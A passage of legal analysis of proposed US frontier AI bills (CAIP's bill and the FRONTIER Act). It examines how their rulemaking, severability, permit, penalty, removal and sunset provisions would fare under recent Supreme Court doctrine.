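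If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 legislative days left in a session, the next Congress gets a new period to review it, which puts the rule in danger if power has changed hands. A frontier AI rule finished in autumn 2028 would probably face a new Congress and a new president, while one finished in 2027 would not.

### Skipping the wait

Section 6(f)(1) of CAIP's bill would let the Administrator put a rule into effect without the 60-day wait if that was necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk. Suppose someone publishes a way to strip the safeguards from every leading model, and the agency issues a rule on 15 June requiring a fix. The rule would normally take effect in mid-August, but under this clause it could take effect at once.

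Chilson overstated the case in Reason when he wrote that the bill tries to exempt the Administrator from the Congressional Review Act. The clause expressly leaves Congress free to cancel the rule. Mowshowitz thought the power was reasonable in context.

The Congressional Review Act already lets the president waive its waiting period by executive order for an emergency or for national security. CAIP's clause would give that power to an appointee, the Administrator. Mowshowitz believed that courts could review whether a major security risk existed, but he may be wrong, because the act bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it, and CAIP's clause places the Administrator's determination under the act. A company could still challenge the rule itself. A drafter could leave the power with the president, who can act within a day, or state explicitly that courts may review the Administrator's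 reasons.

### The 20 percent clause

Once Congress has canceled a rule, the agency can't issue a substantially similar one unless a later law authorizes it, as GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains. CAIP's section 6(f)(2) would treat a new rule as different if it changed at least one material threshold or consequence by 20 percent.

The bar on similar rules is a problem in a field that changes this fast. Congress might reject a testing rule in 2027 as premature, and the agency might need nearly the same rule in 2029. But 20 percent is a very small change. If Congress canceled a rule that applied above 10²⁵ operations, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the compute used for leading models doubles every year, it grows by 20 percent in about three months. The agency could even reissue the rule at 8 × 10²⁴, which would cover more models than the version Congress rejected.

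Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson here, called the clause shenanigans, and wanted it removed. He suggested that the agency instead flag any new rule that resembled a rejected one, so that Congress could send it back or change its mind.

The clause as Mowshowitz quotes it also cites the wrong provision. It refers to section 802(b)(2), but the bar on similar rules is in section 801(b)(2). A company's lawyers would point out the error, though a judge would probably correct it.

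An agency can replace a rule that Congress has canceled even if the statute doesn't set a percentage for how similar the new rule may be. In 2017 Congress canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on oil and mining companies' payments to governments. The commission issued a substantially different rule in 2020 because the underlying statute still required one. A drafter can therefore protect the agency better by requiring the rule in the statute than by defining similarity with a percentage.

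### The major questions clause

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject an EPA plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, because the agency had relied on vague words in an old statute.

CAIP's section 6(g) responds to that case. It states that Congress intends the agency to reduce the major security risks of advanced AI by "any and all of the methods described in this Act". It also authorizes the agency to make policy judgments about safety measures and directs courts to interpret the act broadly. Mowshowitz disliked the wording, which seemed to him designed to give the agency as free a hand as possible. But he doubted that Congress could keep up with the technology if it had to make each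 detailed decision itself.

The provision on listed methods is well drafted. If the agency refused a training permit, a company could hardly argue that Congress hadn't considered training permits. The instruction to interpret the act broadly is worth much less. If the agency relied on that instruction to stop scientists from publishing research, which isn't among the bill's main powers, a court would probably want to see that power in the text.

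In the newest ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (20 February 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court likewise held, 6 to 3, that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate … importation" didn't authorize tariffs. According to Venable (2026), only three justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review calls the doctrine "more tenuous" after the case.

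That offers a drafter little comfort, since the government lost under both approaches. General words in an emergency law were not enough to support an enormous new power, and CAIP's emergency catch-all has the same weakness.

### Who decides what the statute means

Eleven weeks after CAIP released its bill, the Supreme Court ended the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Under that doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute for 40 years. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they must respect a clear grant of discretion to the agency.

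The change has a large practical effect on definitions. The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set criteria for a "substantial modification" of a model, so a court would mainly check that the criteria were reasonable and within the limits Congress set. The bill doesn't define "loss of control" or direct the Under Secretary to define it, so if a developer denied that an incident counted, a judge would decide without deferring to the agency.

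The best structure is probably the one in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, in which Congress writes a basic definition into the statute and expressly lets the agency issue and update a more technical one. CAIP's bill does this for its compute tiers but leaves the definition of “extremely high-concern” systems entirely to later rules. That is probably still constitutional, because in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Supreme Court kept its lenient test, which requires Congress to supply only an “intelligible principle”. CAIP's bill lists several considerations to guide the definition.

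### Instructions to judges

CAIP's section 6(i) would make it harder for courts to strike down rules that tighten a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI. A court could weaken or set aside such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would pose no major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. The idea is that wrongly striking down a safety rule may do more harm than wrongly upholding it.

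Chilson objected both to this limit on judges and to what he called a one-way ratchet, which lets the Administrator update rules but makes them hard to loosen. Mowshowitz didn't love the limit on judges either. He first thought a judge would laugh at it, though Google's Gemini model predicted that courts would respect it. He accepted it because it still allows some review.

Section 6(i) makes judicial review too narrow. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold for monthly tests from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³ without explanation. Ordinarily, a court would send the rule back as arbitrary. Under section 6(i), a start-up would have to prove that removing the rule posed no major security risks, which might require secret information about other companies' models.

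The second exception applies "clear and convincing", a standard for proving facts, to whether an agency has exceeded its authority, which is mostly a question of law. After *Loper Bright*, a judge who thought the agency had probably exceeded its powers would be very reluctant to uphold the rule just because the case against it fell short of "clear and convincing". A drafter who wants courts to be careful could keep the ordinary standard and tell judges to leave a flawed safety rule in force for a fixed period, such as 120 days, while the agency corrects it.

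### Asking courts to repair the law

Most long statutes have a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. CAIP's version begins by warning that even a short interruption in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. It would keep the rest of the act in force unless doing so would be counterproductive for security. It also says that courts "should amend" the unconstitutional part to reduce risk as far as the Constitution permits, rather than leave the act ineffective.

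Matt Mittelsteadt, a critic of the bill, thought this came close to declaring AI too scary for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz disliked the clause at first but came to think it was good law. His example was the Affordable Care Act, whose requirement to buy health insurance survived in 2012 because the Supreme Court treated the penalty as a tax. If the Court had disagreed, he would have wanted it to be able to turn the penalty into a real tax, and Congress could have changed the result later.

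Mittelsteadt exaggerates, since the clause expressly accepts constitutional limits. But Mowshowitz's defense conflicts with the separation of powers. Courts can read a statute narrowly or remove part of it, but they regularly refuse to write a new one. Suppose a court held that the agency couldn't require permits to publish model weights. To amend the act, the judge would have to make a legislator's choice among substitutes, such as a 30-day notice, a higher compute threshold or a ban limited to models that help with pathogens.

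Congress can write a fallback into the law so that a judge who strikes down a provision does not have to devise a replacement. A 1985 budget law included a fallback procedure in case courts rejected its main one, and the fallback took effect when the Supreme Court did so in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). An AI bill could likewise provide that if a court strikes down the permit requirement for publishing model weights, developers must instead give the agency 30 days' notice and their test results.

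### Permits and free speech

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called CAIP's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterward, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mowshowitz didn't address Duffield's legal argument, but complained that such critics call every bill unconstitutional, whether or not the charge is warranted, and wished for someone who could say which ones courts would actually strike down.

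Duffield's argument only works if the permits restrict speech. The closest precedents concern computer code:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that export licensing of it was a prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and the court never ruled again.
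- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

None of these cases involved model weights, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled whether weights are speech. Developers can argue that weights are information, and that the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The government can answer that nobody reads 400 billion numbers to learn what a developer thinks. People use weights to run a machine, so weights are less like an essay than source code is.

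The strength of Duffield's claim also varies with the permit. Buying chips is conduct, so the hardware permit is fairly safe. Training is mostly an industrial process, though a developer could cite a 1983 case in which the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that fell mainly on large newspapers. If training is how a company makes speech, a license to train looks a little like a license to own a printing press. Publishing weights is the riskiest to license, because the permit requirement would directly stop a person from sharing a file.

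If a court treated the permits as rules about conduct that also affect speech, the government would need an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, such as preventing a pandemic, and couldn't restrict much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied a similar test and upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely on national security grounds. By that standard, Duffield's "abjectly" is wrong for most of the bill.

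Rules about persuasion are easier to challenge in court. ARI includes harmful manipulation and large-scale influence operations among its risk areas. If an examiner required a model to refuse to write certain political messages, the government would be regulating ideas. A drafter could limit these rules to conduct such as running thousands of fake accounts.

A court that considered weights to be speech would scrutinize the permit procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt judicial review, and it put the burden on the censor to go to court and justify a ban. CAIP's process fails that test because the developer has to wait out any delay and appeal any refusal itself. For applications to publish weights, the statute could require the agency to either approve or sue within 30 days. An understaffed agency would then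 let some dangerous models through by default.

A law without permits can still raise First Amendment problems, because the amendment also limits what the government can force companies to say. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish risk assessments. This requirement should be easier to defend if the assessments stick to facts about tests and safeguards, so the agency shouldn't demand opinions on controversial subjects.

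### Fines and juries

In June 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that a person facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial, so the Securities and Exchange Commission could no longer have its own judges impose those penalties. The Court reasoned that cases seeking penalties meant to punish or deter resemble the lawsuits that juries decided when the Seventh Amendment was written.

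Refusing a permit isn't a punishment, so CAIP's panels could probably still decide applications. But a panel that fined a company $5 million for lying in its application would be doing almost exactly what *Jarkesy* forbids. Chilson also objected that fines and fees would fund CAIP's agency, giving it a reason to impose more of them. That conflict of interest would be much worse if the agency also decided who was guilty.

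The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty. ARI's blueprint has the government issue penalties for noncompliance, and a statute based on it should send those cases to court too. The disadvantage is that a jury may have to follow weeks of testimony about how a model behaved in testing. But jurors only need to decide whether the company broke the law, because since 1987 the Supreme Court has let judges set the amount of a civil penalty.

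### Who can fire the head

For 90 years, Congress had created agencies whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed the protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

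A drafter therefore can't protect an AI regulator by giving its head a fixed term or by putting a bipartisan commission in charge. The Federal Reserve is also a poor model. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, on the same day as the FTC decision, the Court ruled narrowly that the administration hadn't let a Fed official argue her case before firing her. The justices had already described the Fed in 2025 as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body, a description that doesn't fit an office that licenses AI models.

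The ruling also weakens one of CAIP's safeguards, the second official who can take an incautious agency head to court. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire that official for bringing the case. The statute's other provisions, such as published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and a right to sue, can still restrain a president who wants to favor or punish a company. *Slaughter* was about the people who lead an agency, so Congress can also keep ordinary job protections for the staff who test models.

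The Constitution also requires the Senate to confirm the most senior officers, but Congress can let a department head appoint "inferior" ones. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, who would write national rules. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for a health panel because the department's Secretary could remove its members and review their recommendations. Adding one sentence that lets the Commerce Secretary review the Under Secretary's rules would make the FRONTIER Act much safer in court.

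Moving CAIP's agency into the Commerce Department would create the same problem for its permit judges. The head of a separate agency can probably appoint them, but if the agency were an office within Commerce, the Secretary would have to.

### The more cautious drafting of 2026

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act's rulemaking authority as "narrow", and the text mostly supports that description. The act lists the subjects for rules, requires public comment on all of them and sets 180-day deadlines for the three main sets. It doesn't require courts to defer to the agency. Its definitions also repeatedly refer to "interstate or foreign commerce", which ties the law to a power Congress clearly has.

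More important, many of the duties are in the act itself. If a court struck down the rule on the minimum contents of safety frameworks, large developers would still have to publish frameworks covering the subjects in the statute. CAIP's bill leaves most of its permit criteria to rules. If a court struck down those rules, the agency would have no lawful way to score applications, but developers would still need permits, so the ruling could accidentally halt all new high-concern models. A drafter should specify what happens to applications in that case, for instance by putting a few basic criteria in the statute.

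The bill's deadlines are of limited use. The bill provides no consequence for missing one, so someone would have to ask a court to order the agency to finish the rule. Rushing to meet one is also risky, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency didn't address serious comments.

Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House names the federal courts in Washington, D.C., only for emergency orders. A company in Texas could challenge the ordinary rules in Texas, and others could file elsewhere and get conflicting rulings. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), a company generally has six years from when a rule first harms it, so a start-up founded in 2034 could challenge a rule from 2027. Short limits are common, although Chilson criticized CAIP for shortening the time to appeal. An AI statute could copy the Clean Air Act, which sends challenges to national rules to one appeals court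 and normally allows 60 days to file them.

The FRONTIER Act has drafting errors too. Its definitions are numbered, but other parts of the bill refer to them by letter. For example, the power to raise the compute threshold applies to the figure in "subsection (l) of section 2", which doesn't exist. Judges usually correct obvious mistakes, but Congress can easily fix this one itself. The bill also has no severability clause. Courts normally try to save the rest of a law when they strike down part of it, but a one-sentence clause would reduce the uncertainty.

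The House bill has no expiry date either, unlike ARI's plan and the June draft. ARI's nine-year limit comes with staggered reviews of each function in the later years and a Government Accountability Office report before the end. According to DLA Piper, sections 111 and 112 of the June draft would have expired after three years.

A three-year limit is too short for a system of private assessment. In the earlier example, a law enacted on 1 March 2027 might produce its first regular assessment in June 2029, and a three-year limit would end the program nine months later. A nine-year limit would give Congress almost seven years of assessments to judge. Renewal matters more under ARI's plan because the regulator can't remove a risk area by itself. Congress would have to decide whether each one still made sense.

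A sunset clause also has to cover matters still pending when the law expires. If the law expired during a lawsuit over a stolen model, the company being sued could argue that it can no longer be punished. The statute should preserve penalties for earlier violations, require developers to keep their records, and specify what happens to any emergency order still in force on the last day.
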